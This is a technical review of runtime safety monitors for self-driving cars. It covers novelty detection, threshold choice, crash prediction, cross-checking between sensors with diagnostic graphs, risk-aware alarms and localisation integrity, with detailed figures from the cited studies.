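GradNorm, which uses the size of the network's gradients, ranked first on noise and tied for last on inverted colours. Its score of 0 on inverted colours means it rated practically every inverted digit as more normal than the ordinary ones. A designer who expected inverted images could reverse the alarm rule, but the monitor would then fail on noise.

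The surveys are consistent with this. Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that no single monitor covers all the risks, and Ferreira and colleagues report that published results conflict. In one of their earlier benchmarks, several methods did poorly despite good results in the papers that introduced them.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Most of these scores measure how much an input differs from the training data, but a car's monitor needs to detect when the network's output is wrong. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers have too often treated these as the same problem. They call an input "out of model scope" if the network gets it wrong. Unlike being out of distribution, which depends only on the data, this depends on the particular network.

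A network's errors are also much easier to define than a departure from its original distribution. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 images in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. The errors at each step can be counted using the correct labels, but nobody can say at which step the images stop belonging to the original distribution.

The experiment paired each of three image collections with nine sets of unfamiliar images, giving 27 datasets. Three of the nine sets contained new classes, three contained ordinary images that had been brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three contained images altered by an attacker to fool the network. The experiment compared six monitors, including softmax confidence, energy and Mahalanobis distance, on each dataset with two networks, for a total of 54 scenarios.

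Because they knew where each image came from, they could also simulate a perfect novelty detector, which flagged every unfamiliar image and no familiar one. Even in the scenarios with new classes, its median detection rate for the network's errors was below 93%. It did worse on the distorted and attacked images.

The 7% depends heavily on the mix of images, which favored the detector. A network that gets 93% of familiar images right would make 700 errors on 10,000 familiar images. On 10,000 images from new classes, it would make 10,000 errors, because none of its labels can be correct. A perfect novelty detector would miss the 700 errors on familiar images, or 6.5% of the 10,700 total. With only 100 images from new classes, it would miss 700 of 800 errors, or 87.5%. Everyday driving is probably closer to the second case, because most of what the car encounters resembles something in its training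 data.

Networks make errors on familiar images because training never makes them perfect, even on their own training data. One of the networks in the study misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on. A pedestrian detector trained on thousands of images of people in dark coats at dusk will still miss some of those people. A novelty detector will accept those images because they are familiar.

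Novelty can be harmless because networks generalise. A network trained without images of people in carnival costumes may still recognise such a person from the head and legs. In the brightness test, a monitor that rejected every image after the first step would have discarded a correct answer four times out of five. A driverless car with such a monitor would keep slowing down for things it could handle well.

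The best monitor also depends on the measure used. The box method caught the largest share of actual errors but did not rank first at detecting unfamiliar images, so a buyer who compared monitors only on the second measure could pick the wrong one. Leaving out misclassified training images when fitting the boxes raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%.

It makes sense to test monitors on wrong outputs, as Guérin and colleagues recommend. There are also proofs that in some settings no algorithm can learn to detect novelty reliably. However, Ferreira and colleagues note that methods based on softmax and logits, which detect novelty well, seem to be worse at detecting a model's actual mistakes.

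### Choosing a threshold without knowing the failures

In benchmark tests, researchers often set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of correct outputs and raises false alarms on the other 5%. In a car whose monitor checks the output 20 times a second, that rate produces an average of one false alarm per second. A 1% rate produces one every five seconds. Limiting false alarms to one per hour would require a rate of 1 in 72,000.

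Raising the threshold that far may leave the monitor detecting very little. When Stocco and Calzana set SelfOracle's false alarm target below 1%, its detection rate and false alarm rate both fell towards zero.

It is also hard to know what to tune the threshold against, because the monitor exists to catch failures that nobody foresaw. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested how much this matters. They took 24 monitors (four scores, two networks and three image collections) and nine threats of the same kinds as in the earlier study, which gave 216 cases. In each case they tuned the threshold on four different sets of images:

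- ordinary images alone
- ordinary images and examples of the threat to come
- ordinary images and examples of the eight other threats
- ordinary images and examples of all nine threats

They then needed a measure of what counts as a good threshold. They began with F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct. In 116 of 864 experiments this produced a monitor that rejected every image. They corrected for the imbalance between errors and correct outputs, and also tried a second measure, the g-mean:

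g-mean = √((1 − miss rate) × (1 − false alarm rate))

Thresholds worked best when they were tuned with examples of the threat the monitor would later face, but engineers who have such examples would normally use them to train the perception network. Without them, the best choice was to tune on ordinary images alone, using the g-mean. Adding examples of the eight other threats did not help and often made the results worse. Dang and colleagues suggest that mixing very different threats spreads the scores so widely that the best threshold for the mixture suits none of them.

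The g-mean also did better than the 95% rule on measures that balance misses against false alarms. This balance is wrong for driving because the g-mean ignores how rare real failures are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. A monitor with a miss rate and a false alarm rate of 10% each has a high g-mean of 0.9, but at 20 decisions a second it would raise two false alarms every second. Conformal calibration, a statistical method for setting thresholds, can guarantee a chosen false alarm rate, but only while new data resemble the data used to calibrate it.

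### Missed objects

An output monitor can score every answer an image classifier gives, but it cannot score an object that an object detector has missed. A detector has to find an unknown number of objects. A typical one proposes many candidate regions, gives each a class and a confidence, removes duplicates and reports the regions whose confidence is above a cut-off. If no region containing a pedestrian passes the cut-off, the pedestrian is missing from the object list, and the monitor has no softmax probability or energy to check for that pedestrian. The entries for parked cars nearby may all be correct and confident.

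The type of perception task therefore matters, as Yatbaz and colleagues stress. Semantic segmentation labels every pixel, so it always produces a label where the pedestrian is standing, even if that label is "road". A monitor can then check how uncertain the label is. With a detector, the monitor could examine the candidates below the cut-off, but nearly all of them are background.

Monitoring the input doesn't solve the problem either. If the pedestrian at 60 m is 30 pixels tall and 10 wide, they fill about 0.015% of a 1920 by 1080 pixel image. An autoencoder could completely fail to reconstruct those 300 pixels without much effect on the average error, which depends mostly on the road, the sky and the light.

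Schotschneider and colleagues describe a 2024 monitor by Yatbaz and others that uses activation patterns in a lidar-based detector to tell when the detector has missed an object. It was tested with two different detectors on KITTI and nuScenes, two public datasets recorded on real roads. Activations from earlier layers gave better results than those from the final layer, perhaps because they retain traces of objects that later layers discard.

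A box monitor for camera-based detectors, also from 2024, raises alarms about unfamiliar objects and adds very little computation. However, because it uses layers that process one candidate region at a time, it can't raise an alarm about a pedestrian for whom the detector never proposed a region.

A monitor can also estimate how well the detector is performing on the current image and raise an alarm when the estimate drops, an approach that Yatbaz and colleagues include in their survey. This could work in fog, where the detector misses many objects at once. It is less promising when the detector misses a single pedestrian, since a detector that finds nineteen objects out of twenty is still performing well on average.

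### Predicting a crash seconds ahead

Some monitors try to predict whether the car is about to crash, rather than whether perception is wrong. Stocco and Calzana built one called SelfOracle. They tested it in Udacity's driving simulator with three neural networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering angle. The cars drove at up to 30 mph on three tracks, in 72 simulations. Most of the simulations added darkness, rain, snow or fog, none of which had appeared in training.

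SelfOracle predicted 77% of the crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead, with a false alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions. It raised many more false alarms in bad weather and darkness. With one of the better autoencoders and one of the driving networks, a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms caught 149 of 196 failures but also produced 304 false alarms, so about two-thirds of the alarms were false. This is another case of harmless novelty, because the rain was new to the autoencoder but the car often drove through it without trouble.

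ThirdEye, a successor to SelfOracle, monitored the driving network's internal processing using attention maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence the steering.

*EvoEye*, from July 2026, monitors a complete driving system instead of a single network. It reads the messages from perception, prediction, planning and control, combines the last five frames (a quarter of a second) and estimates the risk of a collision within the next three seconds. The model has about 25,000 parameters and takes 2.5 milliseconds per decision on an ordinary processor.

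The researchers tested the monitor on Apollo, Baidu's driving system, in the CARLA simulator. In one scenario, other cars cut in on a highway. In the other, the car crosses a junction where nothing makes conflicting traffic stop. These results are for the threshold meant to give false alarms on 5% of safe frames. The false alarm counts are calculated from the paper's precision figures.

| | Highway | Junction |
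|---|---|---|
| Frames within 3 s of a collision that it flagged | 48.9% | 64.8% |
| Collisions with at least one warning beforehand | 25 of 25 | 98 of 99 |
| Safe runs with at least one false alarm | about 42 of 50 | about 26 of 33 |
| Median warning time | 4.2 s | 2.8 s |

On the highway, *EvoEye* raised an alarm in every run that ended in a collision (second row), but also in 84% of those that did not (third row). That is a high rate of false alarms for runs that lasted only about 22 seconds on average. The median warning time on the highway is longer than the three seconds that the monitor was trained to predict, so at least half of the warnings there came before the period that counts as dangerous. Some of them were probably false alarms that happened to precede a crash.

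A stricter threshold, meant to give false alarms on 1% of safe frames, helped much more at the junction than on the highway. At the junction, it cut false alarms to about 4 of the 33 safe runs, but the monitor then caught only 64 of the 99 collisions. On the highway, the monitor caught 21 of the 25 collisions but still raised a false alarm in about 30 of the 50 safe runs.

*EvoEye* did much better than an autoencoder that received the same messages but had trained only on collision-free driving. On the highway, at the looser threshold, the autoencoder flagged 11.1% of the dangerous frames. This is good evidence that learning from collisions works better than looking for anything unusual. But the training and test collisions came from the same two simulated scenarios, so *EvoEye* had trained on examples of the threats it would face, an advantage that Dang and colleagues found very valuable.

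The "Evo" in the name refers to a way of collecting more such examples. The system searches for simulated situations in which the monitor's risk estimate is furthest from what happened, adds them to the training data and retrains the monitor. After six hours of this, the share of dangerous frames flagged rose from 48.9% to 56.4% on the highway and from 64.8% to 75.0% at the junction. Of the dangerous frames that the original monitor had missed, the retrained one flagged 31% on the highway and 48% at the junction.

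## Cross-checking what perception reports

When a detector misses a pedestrian, it outputs no confidence value for that pedestrian that a monitor could check, but its output may contradict other data. The lidar detector may list a pedestrian that the camera detector does not, or the camera detector may have listed the pedestrian a twentieth of a second earlier. A monitor can look for such contradictions using only the object lists, so the same check works on a neural network, hand-written code or a detector that a supplier has sealed inside a radar.

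### Rules about objects

*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) adapts assertions from ordinary software to neural networks. In ordinary software, an assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a condition that should always hold is false. A model assertion takes a network's inputs and outputs and returns a score, with zero meaning that it found no problem.

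The paper's driving example compares lidar with camera detections by projecting the lidar detector's three-dimensional boxes onto the camera image and counting those that overlap no camera box. The sample code does not count camera boxes that overlap no lidar box, so a pedestrian whom the camera detects and the lidar misses adds nothing to the score, though a second loop would fix this.

Other assertions need only one sensor. One checks for flicker, such as a car that appears in the first and third frames of a video but not in the second. Another checks for vehicles that overlap in ways solid objects can't. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) adds two more physical rules, that objects must not "teleport" between frames and that every three-dimensional box must contain at least one lidar point. A monitor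 can check all of these without knowing what is really on the road.

Kang and colleagues tried assertions in four applications, including driving and the classification of heart readings. Each assertion took at most 60 lines of code, and between 88% and 100% of the alarms pointed to real errors. The network had made many of those errors with high confidence, so a softmax monitor would have accepted them. These percentages are good for so little code, but they measure only false alarms. The miss rate remains unknown because the assertions check only for kinds of error that a developer has already noticed.

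### One rule in temporal logic

Rules about time get ambiguous quickly in ordinary language, so researchers write them in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "in the next frame" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". Take this rule: an object that the detector sees with high confidence, well inside the image, may not vanish in the next frame. In symbols:

□ ∀a: (P(a) > 0.8 ∧ inside(a)) → ◯ ∃b: (b = a ∧ P(b) > 0.7)

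The symbol □ means "at every frame" and ◯ means "in the next frame". P(a) is the detector's confidence in object a, and inside(a) is true if the object's bounding box lies away from the edges of the image, where objects leave the view naturally. The expression b = a means the tracking software has given detections a and b the same identity number.

The thresholds come from *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021), which presents a tool that checks such rules while the car is driving. Its version is a backward rule, which requires any object detected confidently now to have been there in the previous frame. This catches objects that appear suddenly, but not a pedestrian who disappears from the list and never returns. The forward rule catches that pedestrian, but adds a one-frame delay because the monitor has to wait for the next frame.

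A second rule in *PerceMon* requires each object's box to overlap its box in the previous frame by more than 30%. This threshold is lenient. At 20 frames a second, a pedestrian half a metre wide who crosses at 1.5 m/s moves 7.5 cm between frames. If the camera is still, the boxes should overlap by about 85%.

*PerceMon* uses Spatio-temporal Quality Logic, which extends the earlier Timed Quality Temporal Logic. The earlier language could express rules about an object's class and confidence but not about the space it occupies. Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, developed by Hekmatnejad and colleagues, can also handle regions in three dimensions. One of their rules requires perception to assign a class to a new object within one second and then keep it. In a recording from the KITTI dataset, a detector broke this rule by reclassifying a cyclist as a pedestrian within three frames. Uber's fatal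 crash in Tempe in 2018 shows why a stable class matters. Several sensors had detected the pedestrian, but perception never settled on one class and so could not predict the pedestrian's path.

More expressive languages need more computation. Hekmatnejad and colleagues check recordings after the drive, whereas Balakrishnan and colleagues ran live tests, in which the vanishing-object rule took 14 microseconds per frame with five objects and 540 with ten. That is still quick, but doubling the number of objects multiplied the time by almost 40. A busy junction can have far more than ten objects. Balakrishnan and colleagues measured only computing time, not how many perception errors the rules caught.

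The rule above would also raise false alarms. A pedestrian who walks behind a parked van disappears from the middle of the image, and a tracker that gives the same pedestrian a new number breaks the rule even though the detector missed nothing. Designers can add exceptions for hidden objects, but this makes the rules more complicated. The more serious gap, which they can't repair, is that a rule about vanishing applies only to objects that perception has detected at least once. If perception never detects the pedestrian in the dark coat, the list of objects stays consistent from frame to frame and the rule raises no alarm.

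A consistency check can also fail by using the wrong coordinates. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors that check whether a driving model's written reasoning agrees with the path it then produces. In one case the model's reasoning was to nudge left, but its path ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's initial heading. The road curved right, and the car did move left relative to its lane. Giving the monitor positions relative to the lane removed many such false alarms, and the best version reached an F1 score of 0.82.

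### When two detectors disagree

Comparing two sensors can reveal a pedestrian who was never on the camera's list, which no rule about time can do. The smallest case has a lidar detector, a camera detector and one test that passes if their lists agree. With one real pedestrian ahead, there are four possibilities:

| Lidar detector | Camera detector | Agreement test |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the pedestrian | Lists the pedestrian | Passes |
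| Lists the pedestrian | Misses the pedestrian | Fails |
| Misses the pedestrian | Lists the pedestrian | Fails |
| Misses the pedestrian | Misses the pedestrian | Passes |

A failed test does not show which detector is wrong, as with two processor cores in lockstep. The lidar might have missed a real pedestrian, or the camera might have reported one who wasn't there. To be safe, the car could brake in both cases, but it would then brake for every false detection from either detector. In the bottom row, both detectors miss the pedestrian and the test passes, which is worse. The test's value therefore depends on how often the two detectors fail together.

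A third detector helps with the first problem. If lidar and radar both report the pedestrian and the camera does not, the camera is probably at fault. Most cars with three kinds of sensor have them for driving, so the monitor can use them at no extra cost. But as *TRIM* points out, fitting extra sensors purely for monitoring is not always worth the cost in a production vehicle.

### Diagnostic graphs

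Antonante and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into a general method in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*. They start from the graph of modules and outputs and list the failure modes of each, the specific ways it can go wrong. A camera detector's output might omit, misplace or misclassify an object. Each failure mode is either active or inactive at a given moment.

The designer then adds tests. A test's scope is the set of failure modes that could make it fail. The agreement test above has two failure modes in its scope, "the lidar detector missed an object" and "the camera detector missed an object". A diagnostic graph links each test to the failure modes in its scope. It can also include prior knowledge, such as the rule that a module has failed if its output is wrong.

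At each moment the tests produce a pattern of passes and failures, which the paper calls a syndrome. The monitor then works backwards from the syndrome to the failure modes. Antonante and colleagues' simplest method looks for the smallest set of active failure modes that could explain it:

minimise Σ fᵢ, subject to Σ fᵢ ≥ 1 over the scope of every failed test

Here fᵢ is 1 if failure mode i is active and 0 otherwise. The constraint means that every failed test must have at least one active failure mode to account for it.

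Suppose the lidar, camera and radar detectors are compared in pairs, and only the camera misses a pedestrian. The lidar–camera and radar–camera tests fail, and the lidar–radar test passes. A camera fault alone explains both failures. Faults in both the lidar and the radar would explain them equally well, but the method chooses the smaller set of faults, so it picks the camera.

In the same example, the method would fail if the lidar and radar both missed a real pedestrian and only the camera detected one. The three tests would give the same results, so the smallest explanation would still be a camera fault, and a car that acted on it would discard the one correct detection. Preferring the explanation with the fewest faults makes sense when faults are rare and independent, but less so at dusk or in heavy rain, when the same conditions can impair several sensors at once.

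### How many faults a graph can identify

*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) traces the theory of cross-checking to 1967 work on computer processors that test one another. A diagnostic graph is κ-diagnosable if the syndrome (the set of test results) always correctly identifies every active failure mode when at most κ are active.

A theorem from 1974 gives conditions for this. It assumes that each test compares exactly two failure modes, fails whenever just one of them is active, and may pass or fail when both are. With N failure modes, the graph is κ-diagnosable if:

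- κ ≤ (N − 1) / 2
- every failure mode is in the scope of at least κ tests
- for each whole number q from 0 to κ − 1, every group of N − 2κ + q failure modes shares tests with more than q failure modes outside the group.

The first condition limits how many faults the graph can identify, however many tests are added. Two detectors give (2 − 1) / 2 = ½, so κ is 0 and the graph can't identify even one fault, as the table showed. Identifying one fault takes at least three detectors, and two faults take at least five.

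Five processors may not be enough to identify two faults, because it also matters which processors test which. The 2020 paper gives the example of five processors in a ring, each testing only the next. If two neighbours fail, the only processor testing one of them is itself broken, and its result may be wrong. The ring can therefore identify one fault but not two. The third condition rules out a subtler problem, in which there are plenty of tests but they are concentrated within small groups of processors, with few between groups.

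Everything here depends on how reliable the tests are. For the perception system in their experiments, Antonante and colleagues calculate κ under three assumptions:

| If at least one failure mode in a test's scope is active | κ |
|---|---|
| The test always fails | 5 |
| The test always fails, unless all of them are active | 3 |
| The test may pass or fail | 0 |

Even the guarantee of 3 covers fewer detector errors than the number suggests, because every wrong output in this graph also counts as a failure of its module. One detector that misses a pedestrian therefore activates two failure modes, and two detectors that miss the same pedestrian activate four, one more than the guarantee covers. The last row is the least reassuring because it describes the assumption the researchers used when they ran the smallest-set method. They call tests of that kind the easiest to implement in practice.

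With a guarantee of zero, the method may still work, but nothing rules out failure. The paper also offers a probabilistic guarantee that bounds the average number of mistakes, which requires test data that resemble future driving.

### The Apollo experiments

Antonante and colleagues tested their monitors on version 7 of Baidu's Apollo in the LGSVL simulator. The simulated car detected obstacles with a lidar, a radar and a front camera. Apollo produces a list of obstacles from each sensor with a separate detector, then fuses the three lists into a fourth. The monitors compare the four lists in pairs and check each of the six pairs for three failure modes (missing or phantom objects, positions more than 2.5 m apart, and different classes), which makes 18 tests.

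The test for missing objects counts the objects each sensor reports in the area both can see, and fails if the counts differ. If the camera missed a pedestrian and reported one nonexistent object at the same moment, the counts would match, although the position test might then fail.

The ten scenarios included a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck, an overturned truck in the lane, cars cutting in from either side and two turkeys walking into the road. The researchers varied the time of day and the weather and ran the tests every 0.3 seconds. They trained the learning-based monitors on 1,320 snapshots and tested all the monitors on 165 others from the same scenarios.

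Besides the smallest-set method, the comparison included a factor graph (a probability model that learns how often each test misses a failure or raises a false alarm), several graph neural networks and two crude baselines. When a test fails, the first baseline marks everything the test covers as faulty. The second marks only the less reliable of the two sources, using a fixed ranking that puts radar first and the camera last.

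| Method | Accuracy at identifying which failure modes are active | Accuracy at detecting that something has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Best graph neural network | 92.8% | 76.7% |
| Mark the less reliable source | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Smallest set of faults | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| Mark everything in scope | 84.9% | 89.1% |

The factor graph has the highest identification accuracy, but it beats a fixed ranking of sensors by less than one percentage point on 165 snapshots. Accuracy also overstates how well every method finds failures, because it counts each inactive failure mode that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged. The factor graph found only 67% of the actual failures, and 85% of those it reported were real.

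The simple methods are better at detecting that something is wrong. They raise an alarm as soon as any test fails, whereas the factor graph may attribute the failure to the test itself. The factor graph's lower score comes mostly from its results on modules; on outputs alone it reached 88.5%. Antonante and colleagues conclude that a simple baseline is enough for detection. A car that only has to decide whether to stop may therefore not need the more sophisticated methods. Identifying what has failed matters more if the car is to keep driving on its working sensors.

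Combining two consecutive snapshots also allowed tests across time. This raised the best method's precision on outputs from about 90% to 97%, considerably reducing false reports. The factor graph was fast enough, taking under a millisecond for one snapshot and about 2.5 milliseconds for two.

An eleventh scenario tests the monitor on a road it was not trained on. A deer crosses in front of the car, and the radar detects it but the camera doesn't. The camera–radar test fails, and the alarm comes 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car is travelling at 8.43 m/s, about 30 km/h, and needs only 1.4 seconds to stop when braking at 6 m/s². Over ten runs in different light and weather, the average warning was 7.54 seconds, with no false alarms.

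Then the alarm stopped while the car was still approaching the deer. The deer had moved from the radar's field of view into the lidar's, and the lidar detector missed it too. Because the camera and lidar both showed an empty road, no test failed until the radar detected the deer again. A car that kept braking after the first alarm would have stopped in time, but one that released the brakes when the alarm cleared might not have. The researchers suggest that the test should account for the fact that an object that leaves one sensor's view is probably still there.

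The low speed also made the warning much longer. At 8.43 m/s the car takes 7.19 seconds to cover about 60 m, but at 20 m/s it would take three seconds. In the earlier braking example, a car at that speed and distance could tolerate half a second of delay, and tests that run every 0.3 seconds may use up more than half of that.

Later work looks for evidence beyond the object lists. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) predicts what perception would report under each possible fault and compares these predictions with the actual reports. It also uses the robot's control commands, which can make a fault easier to detect and trace to its source.

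### Errors that change the risk

Perception systems often make mistakes, but most are harmless. For example, missing a car on the far side of a divided highway does not affect the plan. Antonante, Veer and colleagues propose raising an alarm only if a mistake makes the planned path more dangerous (*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2023).

Their monitor starts after another monitor, such as a diagnostic graph, detects a failure. It builds an alternative scene that corrects the suspected mistake. For example, if the radar detected an obstacle that fusion then discarded, the alternative scene includes that obstacle. A prediction network generates 1,000 possible futures for both the perceived scene and the alternative, assuming the car follows its current plan. Each future gets a score that rises when the car and another road user come dangerously close.

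Let A be the cost in the scene that perception reported and B the cost in the alternative scene. The monitor estimates

relative risk = Pr(B > θ | A ≤ θ)

where θ is a cost that a chosen share p of the futures in the reported scene stay at or below. In the best-performing setting p is 0.99, so θ is close to the worst that the car expects on the basis of what it has perceived.

The two costs are related, since most of the scene is the same in both, but the monitor samples them separately, so the samples don't show how they are related. The monitor therefore uses the lowest value that the relative risk could have. Ignoring a correction for the limited number of samples, this value is 1 − F / p, where F is the share of futures in the alternative scene with a cost of at most θ. The alarm threshold is 0.9, so the alarm sounds only if F is below about 0.1, which means that at least nine in ten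 futures in the alternative scene must be worse than nearly everything the car expected.

In the dusk example, the reported scene is an empty road, where almost every future is safe. Adding a pedestrian 60 m ahead makes almost every future dangerous if the car keeps to its plan, so the relative risk is close to 1. Adding a parked car across the street changes the risk very little.

The researchers built 100 scenarios by hand from NuPlan, a public driving dataset, with missed objects, phantoms, wrong speeds and positions, and errors in the car's own location. In 24 of them the car crashed. The counts below follow from the paper's accuracy and recall figures:

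| Monitor | Crashes flagged, of 24 | False alarms in 76 runs without a crash | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative risk | 22 | 5 | 3.0 s |
| Probability of a collision | 22 | 57 | 3.5 s |
| Worst case, with everyone steering towards a collision | 23 | 71 | 5.8 s |

This is far fewer false alarms, with at most one more missed crash. The other two monitors raise more false alarms mainly because they measure danger whether or not perception has made an error. They raise an alarm when a correctly detected car cuts in, even though the planner already has that car on its list.

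However, the experiment tests only the last step. It assumes that something has already detected the failure, and it builds the alternative scene from the simulator's true positions, with random error of about 20 cm in position added. On a real road, the monitor would have to construct that scene from the sensors that still work. If none of them has detected the pedestrian, there is no reason to put one in the scene. The calculation also takes 0.29 seconds on average, during which a car at 20 m/s travels nearly 6 m, though the researchers expect a faster prediction network to shorten this time a lot.

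### A monitor in a test car

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) combines cross-checking with novelty detection and tests both in a real car. Its function monitor compares the object lists of several neural networks. It uses a simpler test of relevance than relative risk, checking only objects inside a "Safe Zone" around the car, whose size and shape depend on speed, steering angle and braking distance. A majority of the networks must confirm each object in the zone, and before fusion the design drops outputs that disagree.

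One design uses autoencoders and related methods to check the camera image for scenes unlike the training data. When it detects one, it switches from the neural networks to a backup that doesn't use machine learning. The backup groups nearby lidar points and classifies each group by size and shape, with rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. It would not share the networks' training data, but it would share the lidar with one of them, so a lidar fault could affect both.

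The team fitted the system to a Volkswagen ID.3 and drove it in a car park in Clausthal, Germany. In one test they put a box with a picture of a car on it in the car's path. The camera network classified the box as a truck, while the lidar network detected no vehicle. The car made an emergency stop when the box entered the Safe Zone. Stopping was sensible because, as in the earlier two-detector case, there could be no majority when the two networks disagreed.

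In the other test a person lay on the ground in front of the car. The anomaly monitor flagged the unusual posture and the car stopped. After the team retrained the network on the recorded scene, the network recognised the person as a pedestrian and the alarm no longer sounded. This shows that recording anomalies can produce useful training data, but repeating a scene from the training set is an easy test.

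Aslam and colleagues describe the evaluation as qualitative and give no miss rates or false alarm rates. They also did not test the switch to the backup, which would let the car keep driving. The backup may not have detected this pedestrian, since a shape rule meant for people standing up may not fit someone lying on the road.

### Correcting the output instead of raising an alarm

A monitor that detects an unreliable distance estimate has options other than stopping the car. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) replace perception's estimate with a more cautious one and let the car keep driving.

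One method trains a neural network on about 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs collected in varied weather. The network learns to turn each output into a set of true states that could have produced it. For example, perception might report the car ahead at 40 m, when such reports in the training data went with true distances between 28 and 43 m. While driving, the system picks the riskiest state in the set, here 28 m, and the controller brakes or steers as if that were the true distance.

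A theorem guarantees safety under three main assumptions. The controller must be safe when perception is perfect, an action that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one, and the learned set must always contain the true state.

The researchers tested this in CARLA on a car following another vehicle, with three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers, for a total of 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, all 54 ended safely. With real detectors for vehicles and lanes, only the nine clear-weather scenarios did. In the other 45, the car hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane. With the correction, 33 of those 45 also ended safely, and runs took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception.

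In the 12 runs that it did not rescue, the true state was outside the learned set at some point, so the theorem's last assumption did not hold. On test data, the set contained the true state only 91.2% of the time. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that any method that learns the set from data will have this problem.

The results suggest that the controller also matters. Nine of the 12 failures came from one controller, and another had none in the same weather on the same roads. A car can evidently survive some moments outside the learned set, depending on how it steers and brakes, but the theorem doesn't show which moments.

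The method also works only for objects that a detector has already found. It was built for a known vehicle ahead whose distance is uncertain, and its state estimate doesn't include a pedestrian whom every detector has missed.

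## Knowing when the vehicle has lost its position

A car can detect every pedestrian and vehicle around it and still drive into oncoming traffic if its estimate of its own position is a metre off. Comparing object lists may not reveal this error, because perception locates objects relative to the car and can do so correctly even when the car's estimated map position is wrong. Localisation therefore needs its own monitors, and much of the theory behind them comes from aviation.

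### How a car finds its position

A satellite receiver calculates its distance to each satellite from the travel time of a radio signal. It has to solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and the offset of its clock (Inside GNSS, *GPS EASY Suite II*), so it needs at least four satellites. In cities, tall buildings block some signals and reflect others, which *Towards High-Definition 3D Urban Mapping* identifies as a major cause of poor positioning. A reflected signal travels farther, so the receiver overestimates the distance.

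Wheel sensors and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, need no outside signal, so they keep working in a tunnel. But they only measure movement, so their errors accumulate. An uncorrected error of 0.05 m/s² in sideways acceleration puts the estimated position off by 10 cm after two seconds and by more than 60 cm after five seconds, the stopping time in the earlier braking example.

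Many self-driving cars correct this drift by matching lidar data to a map. *Robust Localization for Autonomous Vehicles in Highway Scenes* (2026) describes a system with two maps. One divides space into 0.8 m cubes and records the average position and spread of the lidar points in each. The other divides the ground into 12.5 cm squares and records how strongly each reflects laser light. As the car drives, the system compares the lidar data with both maps at many positions around the predicted one and picks the position that fits best. A Kalman filter then combines this position with the inertial data, giving less weight to the source with the higher estimated uncertainty.

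Matching camera images to a map is cheaper. But according to *BEVMAPMATCH* (2026), most such methods designed for places with poor satellite reception rely on a rough satellite position and search only a small area around it. If that position is badly wrong, the true one may lie outside the search area.

Matching can also fail when the starting point is good. The walls of a smooth tunnel look the same at every metre, so they don't show how far along it the car is. Identical pillars or parallel lanes can make several positions fit almost equally well. The map may also be out of date. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) tested the lidar matchers in Apollo and Autoware, another driving system, on recordings with the lane markings removed or shifted by half a lane. Neither matcher relied much on the markings. If a road crew moved the lane lines but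 left the buildings and signs alone, a matcher like this could still compute the right position, and the car would follow the old lanes on its map.

### Alert limits and protection levels

In aviation, a navigation system has to estimate how wrong its position might be. Reid, Houts and colleagues (2019), in *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*, apply three aviation concepts to cars:

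- **Alert limit:** the largest position error that is still safe.
- **Protection level:** the system's current estimate of the largest error it could have, at a chosen level of risk.
- **Integrity risk:** the probability that the error is dangerously large and the system gives no warning.

The alert limit for sideways position depends on the widths of the car and the lane. A car 1.9 m wide in the centre of a 3.6 m lane has (3.6 − 1.9) / 2 = 0.85 m of clearance on each side. Some of this is set aside for control error, because the car never follows its planned path exactly. If that allowance is 0.35 m, the alert limit is 0.5 m.

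The protection level comes from statistics. If errors follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ, and the acceptable risk is one in ten million, then

protection level = 5.33 × σ

With a standard deviation of 8 cm, the protection level is 0.43 m, which is below the alert limit, so the car can continue. At 10 cm it is 0.53 m, and the car has to degrade. The extra 2 cm raises the probability of an error above 0.5 m more than a thousandfold, from about 4 in ten billion to about 6 in ten million.

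There are four possible outcomes, shown here for an alert limit of 0.5 m:

| Outcome | Protection level | True error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | 0.43 m | 0.10 m | The car drives normally |
| Unavailable | 0.53 m | Any | The car degrades, often needlessly |
| Misleading | 0.43 m | 0.46 m | The protection level is wrong, but the error is still within the alert limit |
| Hazardously misleading | 0.43 m | 0.70 m | The car may leave its lane without an alarm |

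The car can detect the second outcome by comparing two numbers it already has. It can't tell the other three apart because its true error is unknown.

Integrity risk depends on both how often localisation fails and how often the monitor misses a failure. If dangerous position errors occurred once every 1,000 hours, limiting undetected errors to 10⁻⁸ per hour would require a monitor that missed no more than one in 100,000.

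### How accurate localisation has to be

Reid and colleagues at Ford derived the best-known set of requirements for cars on US roads. For a freeway, they assumed the widest and longest standard passenger vehicle, 2.1 m by 5.8 m, in a 3.6 m lane. On the tightest bend they considered, this left 0.72 m on each side. A heading error uses up part of that margin because it swings the ends of the car outward. They allowed 0.15 m for a heading error of 1.5 degrees, which left 0.57 m for position error.

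| | Freeway | Local street |
|---|---|---|
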